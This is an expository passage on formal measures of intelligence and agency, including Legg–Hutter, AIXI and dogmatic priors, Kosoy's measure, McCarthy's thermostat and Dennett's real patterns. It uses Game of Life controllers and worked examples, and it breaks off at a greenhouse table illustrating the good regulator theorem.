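The designer also no longer knows in advance what ash to expect, because it may differ from one rule to the next and statistics gathered for Life may not apply. One rule in the family turns every cell off at the first step, and another turns every cell on. No controller could survive under either, so a threshold of 99% is reasonable only if the prior gives such rules very little weight.

Surroundings that reduce uncertainty about the initial conditions can also make it harder to reduce uncertainty about the laws. Orderly surroundings are easy to predict but may leave most of the rule untested. In an empty grid, every cell beyond the controller's reach is off and has no on neighbours. If such cells stay off, the controller can learn about the other 17 cases of the rule only from its own body or by disturbing something. Random surroundings are excellent for testing a rule because they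 contain every case, but they are useless for predicting unseen cells.

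## How do measures based on a universal prior score a simple rule?

The universal prior can assign weights to whole environments as well as to rows of cells. A policy can then be given a single score by adding up its performance in every computable environment, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. The score depends only on behaviour, so a fixed-rule controller can be scored like any other system.

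### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a number as a definition of machine intelligence. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ. The sum includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment can dominate the sum by offering larger rewards. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

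Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward the use of Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. An agent that assumes simple patterns will sometimes be wrong, but it should do well on average under these weights.

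Success can come from luck rather than intelligence. Suppose a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note after each "yes". A sensible player soon says yes every time. But the questioner will shoot a player who says yes in the thirteenth round, so someone who misses the pattern may survive by luck. A rule fixed in advance can also succeed by luck. Adding up results from many environments limits how much one lucky success can contribute to the score.

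Each environment's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does, in which case an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score in it.

### Ten steps in three worlds

The ten-step game described earlier can show how the measure scores a simple rule. Suppose each payoff is worth 0.1, so the total never exceeds 1, and there are only three worlds. Action 0 always earns the payoff in world A, and action 1 always earns it in world B. In world C, the action that earns it alternates, starting with 0. If the shortest programs for these worlds take one, two and three bits, the worlds have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

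| Policy | Earns in A | Earns in B | Earns in C | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Always play 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Start with 0, then play 0 after a payoff and 1 after none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| Start with 0, switch after a loss | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7375 |
| Identify the world | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8375 |

The policy in the third row is a fixed-rule controller that senses only the latest payoff. It has the highest score of the eight such rules that don't use chance. The switching player in the fourth row also uses its own last action. It adapts well to world B, but in world C it is always one step behind.

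The last policy plays 0 first. If that earns no reward, the world must be B, so the policy plays 1 from then on. If it earns a reward, the world is A or C, and the policy plays 0 again. If the second 0 earns no reward, the world is C, so the policy follows the alternation for the rest of the game. It misses one reward in B and one in C. A player who knew the world in advance would score 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, but the best possible score without that knowledge is 0.8375.

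"Always 0" therefore gets about two-thirds of the best possible score without sensing or learning anything. Chollet's measure, by contrast, gives no credit to a rule whose whole solution was built in.

As in the two-world game, learning adds less when one world has much more weight than the others. Here, an agent that identifies the world scores 0.275 more than "always 0", but it would score only 0.011 more if the weights of B and C were 1/100 and 1/200.

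Legg and Hutter expected real systems to follow a similar order. They ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with little weight, while the basic learner would pick up easy regularities in many simpler ones. A longer memory raises the score further, as does planning ahead, which helps on a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward until the ride down. These rankings rest on argument rather than measurement because no program can compute Υ.

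### AIXI

An agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment can use decision theory to choose the best actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) extends this theory to agents that don't know those probabilities. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses the universal prior in their place. At each step, it gives every computable environment a weight based on its complexity and how well it fits the history so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, allowing for its own later choices.

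If the three worlds were the only ones, AIXI would be the policy in the last row of the table. At the start, action 0 earns a reward in worlds with a combined weight of 5/8, and action 1 earns one only in B, which has a weight of 1/4, so AIXI plays 0. A reward then rules out B and leaves A four times as likely as C, so AIXI plays 0 again.

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score because it maximizes the same weighted sum that defines the score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent has the maximal score if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it gets the most expected reward under the chosen prior.

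AIXI has a short definition, but no computer can run it because K is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that programs can still come as close to its score as anyone likes. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less weight. If each step counts half as much as the one before, all the steps after step 20 together count for about a millionth of the total. A table that listed AIXI's action in every situation up to step 20 would therefore score almost exactly as well as AIXI. With two possible inputs at each step, the table would need about a million entries.

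Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but a very simple program could use it. The program would even learn by the definition used here, because it looks up the whole history, although everything it learns was in the table from the start.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's set of environments excludes a world containing a second AIXI, because that world is not computable in the required sense. Results that assume the true world is in the set do not apply to such a world. The two identical controllers in Kennaway's symmetrical grid do not cause this problem, since everything in Life is computable.

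### What happens on a different machine

The weights depend on the choice of universal machine because Kolmogorov complexity does. A machine with a one-bit program for B and a two-bit program for A would swap their weights in the ten-step game. "Always 0" would then score 0.3125 instead of 0.5625, while the best possible score would only fall to 0.825.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of universal machine to have only minor effects. One universal machine can simulate another with a fixed translating program, so changing machines alters any object's complexity by at most a constant. Solomonoff's error bound for pure prediction also grows only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that no similar guarantee exists for an agent that chooses its own actions.

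Their main device is the *dogmatic prior*, which they build from an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as "always 0". They define an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives no reward from then on. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The mixture is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

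Suppose ε is 0.01. As long as the agent plays 0, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities don't change and the punishing environment stays at about 99%. If the agent departs from the policy, it can expect a reward of at most 0.0099, since it earns something only in the remaining 1% or so. AIXI will therefore keep playing 0 as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. Because it never tries the other action, it never learns that the punishment isn't real.

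Leike and Hutter drew three conclusions about scores, each of which holds for any ε above zero, however small:

- For any universal prior used to set the weights, there is another one such that an AIXI built on it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any given AIXI, there is a universal prior under which it scores at most ε, although the best policies score at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

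The first conclusion comes from making AIXI dogmatic about a terrible policy. The second comes from finding AIXI's first action, then giving nearly all the prior's weight to an environment where that action earns nothing forever and any other action earns the maximum. The third conclusion covers rules such as "do nothing", "always 0" and the rule in a thermostat. If AIXI is dogmatic about such a rule, it acts almost exactly as the rule would. AIXI has the top score under its own prior, so the rule must score nearly as high.

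Each rule needs its own rigged prior to score highly, and these results do not imply that AIXI does badly on every machine. However, if an agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, all policies tie on a single universal machine. This machine scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that they make no difference to the rewards within those steps.

One defence is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine. This still requires someone to choose the standard machine, and it helps less with simple rules than with complicated ones. Simulating the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The bound on the extra bits for simulating the dogmatic machine on the standard one includes the length of the favored policy, so a shorter rule needs less tampering to look intelligent.

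Leike and Hutter call their machines unnatural, and few people would pick one for a real test. But the two researchers know of no definition of "natural" that would exclude these machines. Markus Müller had tried to find a definition based on how easily machines simulate each other, but found that the stable distribution he needed does not exist.

Dropping the weights does not help either. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments. If a second policy does better in one environment, another environment rewards the first policy and punishes the second at the first point where they differ.

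Michael Timothy Bennett makes a related criticism in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). He argues that the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about how well a program such as AIXI would perform cannot be objective if they treat the program as separate from its interpreter. He proposes describing the system as part of its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) similarly uses the environment as the reference machine. In that paper, the environment is a computation that also runs the agent, and the complexity of the agent's behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it on that environment.

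In Life, this would mean measuring a program by the number of cells needed to run it. The choice of machine would no longer be arbitrary within one world, but it would still differ between worlds, so scores from different worlds might not be comparable.

### An agent that its environment runs

The Legg–Hutter formula treats the agent as separate from the environment and exchanging signals with it, so the agent cannot run out of memory, suffer damage or die. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this separation. They first put the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which could then alter them. They then had the environment carry out the agent's computations as well.

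All that remains for anyone to choose is the agent's initial program, π₁. Its length must not exceed a limit of l bits, which they compare to the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, everything follows the probabilities ρ of the environment. The best initial program is the one with the highest value V, where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ.

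Here πₜ is what the agent has become by step t. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the history so far is, and γₜ is the weight given to step t.

Orseau and Ring used Life as an example nine years before Flint's post. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. They gave the agent a "heart", a pattern that has to survive. If gliders can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time. They thought that if the square was large enough, the agent might have to learn about its surroundings to do this.

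The control question fits the same formula. Flint's corner is an initial program limited to 10^40 bits. The utility would be 1 if the grid showed a smiley face after 10^60 steps and 0 otherwise, and only that step would count. Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole environment at later steps, so there is no need to specify where the controller ends.

Flint and Kosoy differ over ρ. For Flint, ρ combines Life's known rules with the uniform prior. Kosoy asked for something close to how Orseau and Ring usually think of ρ, as a universal distribution adjusted for what people already know, which would include uncertainty about the laws as well as the initial conditions. But the same formula applies with either ρ, and it gives full value to any initial program that works. If a fixed cleaner with stored drawing instructions were the most reliable way to produce the face, it would be optimal,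 and an agent that learned but failed to produce the face would not be.

Orseau and Ring also remark that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. In itaibn0's terms, the formula sets a task for outer intelligence. How much inner intelligence the answer contains depends on ρ, u and l.

Limits on computing can also favor simple rules. Orseau and Ring built on Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, which compares only the policies that a particular machine can run in the time available. In the ten-step game, the rule that scores 0.6875 is optimal for a machine that makes no random choices and cannot remember anything before the latest payoff.

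No embedded agent can be the best in every environment. For any such agent, there is a possible environment that has access to the agent's program and gives that program no reward, while giving every other program the maximum.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy has proposed measuring intelligence by how unlikely it is that something chosen at random would do as well. Take a goal and a prior over environments, and generate a random policy by tossing a coin for each bit of its program. The intelligence of a given policy π, relative to that goal and prior, is

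g(π) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well as π).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits, and each additional bit halves that fraction. *PreDCA*, which describes an alignment protocol that Kosoy devised, writes the same kind of quantity as g(G | U), for a program G and a utility function U.

By this definition, g is at most K(π), the length in bits of the shortest program for π. The coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−K(π)), and π does as well as itself, so the probability in the formula is at least 2^(−K(π)). Measuring K on another universal machine adds at most a constant to this limit.

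A rule with a 20-bit program thus can never score more than 20 bits, whatever the goal or prior. The dogmatic prior could give "always 0" an almost perfect score on the Legg–Hutter measure, but it fails to do so here because a random program also has a fair chance of being "always 0".

The score still depends on the goal, and a poor choice can make anything look purposeful. Every policy is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what that policy does. Kosoy deals with this by charging for the goal and the prior. In her version, π has intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

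K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g.

D(ζ) measures how far ζ is from Solomonoff's prior. Since π does as well as itself, g is at most K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ).

Consider a machine that opens a safe with a stored random code of 1,000 bits. Almost no random program would enter the right code, so the first formula gives a score near 1,000. But the goal "enter this code" also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so subtracting the length of that description leaves a score near zero. A thermostat scores no higher, because its rule, "heat below 19 degrees and stop above 21", is about as long as its goal, "stay between 19 and 21 degrees".

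The penalty for the prior fits Kosoy's objection to Flint. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to worlds that break Life's rules, so a prior that excludes all of them has an infinite D. A controller therefore gets no credit if it works well only when the world is assumed to be Life. It has to do well under a prior that also gives weight to other worlds.

*Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* avoids depending on a single goal in a different way, by measuring how strongly a system tends towards results that are useful for most goals. In Life, clearing ash would be such a result, since a controller needs clear space to make almost any picture. A cleaner that never learned anything might therefore score well.

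### Short rules and short learners

The description-length limit also applies to learners. A learning algorithm with a 1,000-bit program can score at most 1,000 bits, even if it masters thousands of environments. What it learns adds nothing to K, because the program for the whole policy is still 1,000 bits long. If the algorithm is trained before the test, what it stored during training counts as part of the program, so the limit rises.

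A program doesn't score high just by being long. A table of a billion random responses needs a very long program, but it serves no simple goal, so short programs can match its performance. To score high, a system must serve a simple goal that requires a long program. An ordinary difficult goal doesn't require one, because a short program with unlimited time could search through every possible plan.

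For that reason, Kosoy at first thought that the measure made no sense without limits on computing time. She later withdrew this claim, because Solomonoff's prior is not computable and no program can find the best policy for it by searching. A policy that no program can equal has an infinite score. This holds for AIXI despite its short definition, because the score depends on the length of a working program and no program can implement AIXI.

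The unlimited version therefore gives a low score to a compact learning algorithm, which many people would consider a better candidate for intelligence than a long list of stored facts. Kosoy's version with limits on computing can score the algorithm higher, because it counts the time and memory used to prepare and run a program as well as the program's length. Time counts by its logarithm, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much as storing n bits. A short learner that computes for 10^30 steps could gain up to about 100 bits if time and length were weighted equally. A thermostat has a short program and does almost no computing, so the upper limit on its score stays low.

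Kosoy argued that changing the universal machine would alter her measure only by a constant, whereas the same change can reverse a ranking by Legg–Hutter intelligence. This is an improvement for long programs. But if the constant were 500 bits, the choice of machine could account for the whole difference between a 20-bit rule and a 200-bit learner. The measure can show that a thermostat is far below a system that needs millions of bits, but it can't reliably rank the thermostat against the homeostat.

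Her account is also less finished than the work on AIXI. She presented parts of it as conjectures, and later thought her formal statement of one was probably false.

### Agents without a boundary

Kosoy's original measure applies to policies, so it still requires separating the agent from its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They object that the laws of physics do not specify where an agent is, so AIXI needs extra "bridge rules" to connect the physical world to its own inputs and outputs. These rules can be more complicated than the laws themselves. An agent like this also gives too much importance to its own point of view. If somebody covered its camera with a towel, it might seriously consider that physics had changed.

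A hypothesis in the theory describes the physical world together with the results of computations. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which programs the world is running. An agent locates itself by finding where the world runs the agent's program. The physicalist version of g depends on how likely a random policy would be to do at least as well if it replaced that program's policy.

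Goals in this theory can concern things the agent never observes. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Life, and making a smiley face could be a goal in the same way. They also describe how to extend the example to an automaton whose rules are only partly known, which would cover both parts of Kosoy's reply to Flint.

The theory originally required an agent's goals never to rank a world as worse because it ran more computations. An agent that cared only about its own experience therefore had to treat death as the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove this requirement.

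Removing the boundary doesn't raise the limit on a short rule's score. A random draw still produces the controller's own policy with probability at least 2^(−K), so a short rule that filled the whole grid with a smiley face would have the same low limit as one that switched a heater.

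## When is a system better described as an agent than as a mechanism?

Kosoy's measure gives a thermostat a very low score because describing its goal takes about as long as describing its rule. An older dispute is over whether it makes sense to describe a thermostat by its goals at all. If its reactions to temperature explain everything it does, describing its goals may add nothing.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

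John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it could be correct to say that a machine has beliefs and goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a thermostat that turns the heat on a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off a degree above, and changes nothing in between. He ascribed to it the beliefs that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, along with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

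McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps to understand, predict or repair the machine. He preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to account for the behaviour, so he ascribed none to a stone. He did not use complexity as the test, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car even though cars are more complex than thermostats.

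He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he saw some benefit in ascribing beliefs even here, because thermostats measure temperature in many different ways and the same three beliefs describe all of them. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck.

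The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account, in which he calls this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, the property by which a belief is about something. He thought intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of their brains. He considered any theory on which thermostats have beliefs to be false.

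McCarthy replied that he had never attributed beliefs to all machines, and he excluded telephones and light switches. He defended attributing them to a thermostat with the example of a child who is told that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child can then predict that the furnace will shut off, without knowing anything about the wiring.

This reply shows that ascribing beliefs to the thermostat is useful, but Searle could accept that and still deny that it believes anything, because he was asking what a belief is. Most later attempts to separate agents from mechanisms have followed McCarthy in asking instead when a description conveys information.

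### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the *intentional stance*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given what it believes and wants. For example, an observer could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from how its program is supposed to work (the design stance). It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will take an undefended queen.

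One worry is that the beliefs and goals exist only in the observer's imagination. Dennett answered this in *Real Patterns* (1991) with a test based on description length. As Geometry Matters explains, a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description more efficient than the *bit map*, the record of every element one by one, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Geometry Matters illustrates the test with six images, each 65 KB uncompressed. The one with the least noise compresses to 1 KB, and the others to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases, so being a pattern is a matter of degree.

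Dennett's main example was Conway's Game of Life. Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018), written by a critic, quotes his view that every philosophy student should know it well. Suppose a single glider crosses an otherwise empty area of 100 by 100 cells for 200 steps. Recording every cell at every step takes two million bits. Someone who already knows what a glider is can describe the same history in about 18 bits: 14 for its starting position, two for its direction and two for its place in the four-step cycle.

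In Conway's Game of Life, the first state of the grid and the rules give a short description of everything that follows, even if the grid starts out random. Talking about gliders lets one predict step 200 without calculating the other 199, but this is riskier because the prediction fails if something unexpected gets in the way. Dennett extended this to a Life pattern large enough to play chess. In principle one could predict it cell by cell, but an observer who treated it as a chess player could foresee its moves with far less work.

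McCarthy had already imagined Life patterns that would need to take this stance towards each other. His "Life robots" are self-reproducing computers that know the rules of Life and the exact initial state of their world, but they can't predict the future by simulation because the simulation runs more slowly than the world. No cleverer method could work for every pattern, since a robot could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the others.

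This qualifies Kosoy's point about laws and initial conditions that are "simple and known". A designer who knows both can prepare a controller for ordinary ash, but a world full of rival computers would be hard to predict even with complete knowledge of both.

By Dennett's test, there is a real pattern in a thermostat's behaviour. A minute-by-minute record of whether the heat is on has 525,600 entries after a year, and the thermostat's rule reproduces nearly all of them from the temperatures. But the mechanical rule describes the pattern as briefly as the goal does, so the test gives no reason to prefer the goal, except perhaps when one description has to cover thermostats with many different mechanisms.

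### A calculation with agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between describing a system as an agent and as a mechanism into a calculation. It assumes that the observer knows the system's boundaries and records its inputs and outputs at each step. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a goal together with a planner that usually picks one of the best actions for reaching that goal but sometimes makes a mistake.

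The observer gives each possible device a weight, multiplies it by the probability that this device would have produced the recorded outputs, and adds up the results:

M_d = Σ (weight of device d) × (probability of the outputs under d).

A device with a weight of 1/4 that would produce the outputs one time in eight contributes 1/32. M_g is the same sum over goals, with the planner supplying the probabilities. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

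P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Suppose the history has a probability of 2^(−26) under the devices and 2^(−20) under the agents, so it is 64 times as likely under the agents. If the observer started with even odds, the odds for agency are now 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. If the observer had expected only one such system in 100 to be an agent, the same evidence would give odds of 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%.

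For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple and fit about equally well, so the probability stays near one half. Orseau and colleagues say this is why it sits on the "knife edge". They place the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at the other extreme. The network plays at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

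The experimenters tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small walled world with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The experimenters steered the triangle along each path, and the program had to judge from the path alone whether the triangle was better described as an agent or a device.

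Each score in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower is better, and a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The history in the worked case would score 18.0 for the devices and 13.9 for the agents.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
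| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | at least 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Changing balloons partway, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| The same path, if they may not | 64.5 | 92.1 | a trillion to 1 for a device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

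(The paper's figures for the wall-following path disagree with each other, so the table gives the lower odds.)

The agent description scores better for the roundabout path to the blue balloon because the balloon is hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule is unlikely to get there. The wall-following result is less convincing because Orseau and colleagues included only balloons as goals, though they note that people might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Adding wall avoidance as a goal could have made the odds much closer.

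On the path where the triangle switches balloons, its moves are the same in both rows, but the verdict reverses when the observer assumes its goal can change.

The result for random moves also needs care, since the path counts as a device only because the devices fit it slightly less badly than the agents do. Choosing each of the four directions with equal probability fits better than either, and gives any 100-move path a score of 138.6. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* makes a related point about Dennett's test, that a random record can't be shortened but a recipe for producing similar records can be very short, such as "toss a coin" for a record of coin tosses.

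### The cost of describing a planner

The devices in the balloon experiments can't plan, because each one looks only at its last move and the cell in front of it. But Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting all computable devices by the universal prior, and some of those devices can plan. Suppose a general planning program takes 30 bits. Every agent then has a matching device, made of this program and the same goal, with a weight 2^30 times smaller. The odds for agency therefore can't exceed 2^30, or about a billion to one, however long the system pursues its goal.

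A longer planning program would raise the limit. Orseau and colleagues also suggest a prior that penalizes devices for computing time, so devices that plan are penalized more. But agents still aren't penalized for planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on agents for the length of their goals. They don't derive the factor of two from anything more basic, so the line between agents and devices still depends partly on how the observer sets the penalties.

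### Is there a line that doesn't depend on the observer?

Stephen Wolfram doubts that intelligence has any general definition. In *A New Kind of Science*, he considers three candidates: learning, adapting to complex situations, and handling abstract representations. He argues that each occurs in systems that nobody would call intelligent. For example, a fluid can carve a lasting channel in a solid surface, and the channel then affects how the fluid flows, which he counts as a form of learning and memory. He guesses that any workable definition will depend on details of human intelligence.

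The definition of learning used here is narrower than Wolfram's because it requires results to improve. A stream has no results to improve until somebody gives it a goal. If the goal is to reach the sea quickly, carving a channel might count as an improvement. The definition therefore excludes Wolfram's example only if there is a good reason to assign a goal to a thermostat but not to a stream.

According to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, no such reason is independent of the observer's choices. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of them:

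- *A boundary.* Someone who walks with a stick could count it as part of the walker or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- *Being the source of its actions.* A wall hit by a wrecking ball falls over, but few people would call this the wall's action. *Discovering Agents* offers a method for finding agents in a causal model, but its answer depends on which variables the modeller included.
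- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting 20 degrees. One could even say that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock.
- *Adaptation.* If any change in output counts, a policy that reacts to its inputs is adaptive. If only a change in the policy itself counts, the same policy is not.

The last condition applies to fixed-rule controllers. A thermostat counts as adaptive under the first standard but not the second. Even a system that learns fails the second standard if its policy is written as one function of everything it has observed.

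Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument supports. A passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, since it is zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Once someone has picked the frame, the speed is a matter of fact, and for most purposes one frame is plainly more useful. Similarly, the odds in Orseau and colleagues' experiment can be calculated once the boundary, the possible goals and the weights are given.

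The difficulty is justifying the choice of frame. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, as Dennett might, but defer this to later work. They also don't formally prove their main claim. They leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so their argument does not by itself show that intelligence is relative to an observer.

### Agency as independence from the surroundings

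Another approach is to look for agency in the causes of a system's behaviour. In the unreviewed preprint *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024) compare how much a system and its surroundings each affect the system's next state. This is nearly the reverse of Flint's concept of influence, which is about how much a pattern changes everything else.

In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's current state affects its next state only when exactly two of its neighbours are on, which is true of 28 of the 256 possible arrangements of neighbours, or about 11%. In all other cases, the neighbours alone determine the cell's next state.

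McCarthy's thermostat works in almost the same way. When the room is too hot or too cold, the temperature determines whether the heat is on. The thermostat's own state determines this only within the two-degree band in between, where the heat stays on or off as it was.

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands then studied larger patterns, including blocks, blinkers and gliders. Earlier work, such as *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, had set out to list every interaction a glider can have with its surroundings. For each pattern, Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands tried every arrangement of the surrounding cells (between 2^20 and 2^24) and noted which patterns came next. They then looked for cases where the same surroundings would have allowed a different outcome if the pattern had started in another state.

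There were few such cases for a glider. For the change from its first shape to its second, they found one alternative, which accounted for 32 of 32,800 cases. The freedom this left was 0.011 bits of *entropy*, where 0 means the surroundings settle the outcome and 1 means an even choice between two outcomes. The pattern's own influence measured higher than that of its surroundings in only one of their comparisons, when an L-shaped pattern turned into a blinker.

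Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands do not claim that the L-shaped pattern is an agent or chooses anything. In their 2025 revision, they say that determining one's own next state is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The blinker inside a ring of indestructible bricks, described earlier, supports the view that it is not sufficient. The blinker only flashes, even though it is as independent as a pattern can be, since nothing outside the ring can affect it.

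It is less clear that a high degree of independence is necessary. A good controller's next action often has to depend on its surroundings. For example, the machine that tests building sites with sparks would be useless if it kept building whether or not the glider returned. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands also question one part of the measure, which treats a strong tendency towards a single outcome as ideal. They note that a more complex system might be better able to use many possible outcomes.

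### Where learning makes a difference

None of these criteria requires learning. McCarthy asks only that a system's beliefs change reasonably, and a thermostat's beliefs do so through sensing. The cell and the thermostat are independent because they remember a state, but this memory never improves their results. Abel and colleagues' fourth condition would require learning only if an observer insists that the policy itself must change.

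Orseau and colleagues' method allows agents to learn about their surroundings, but it also allows devices to use the whole history, so a system that learns could be either one. In the balloon experiments, the planners already knew the map. AlphaGo's network learned to play Go during training, but it could be frozen before its first match and still be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. In itaibn0's terms, the training belongs to the outer intelligence that produced the network.

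A fixed-rule controller that drew Flint's smiley face from nearly any surroundings would have a strong claim to be an agent by Dennett's test. An observer who knew only its goal could predict the final picture without tracking any gliders, even if the controller treated every block of ash the same way from first to last.

Learning can still strengthen the case for calling a system an agent, because it makes a simple mechanical description go out of date. Each time Ashby reversed a connection in his homeostat, the switches might settle on a new combination out of 390,625. A list of the successive settings would grow by about 19 bits per reversal, or 190 bits after ten, while "it keeps its needles near the centre" would remain true. A fuller mechanical description that included the stepping switches and their table of random numbers would start out longer but wouldn't grow with each reversal,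 so the advantage of describing the homeostat by its goal has a limit.

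## Does successful control require a model of the world?

Ashby's homeostat steadied its needles by trying one setting after another, and it kept no record of what was pushing them. But Conant and Ashby (1970) later claimed to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. If that is true in a strong sense, a pattern that could take over a Life grid would have to contain knowledge of the grid, even if it never learned anything.

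### What the good regulator theorem proves

In the theorem, the state of a system, S, and the regulator's action, R, together determine the outcome, Z. Each state occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which roughly means that the outcome varies as little as possible.

Suppose a greenhouse has cold, mild and hot days equally often, and its regulator can take four actions. The table gives the resulting temperatures.

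| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open vents | Draw blinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 5° | 10° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° | 15° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° | 20° |

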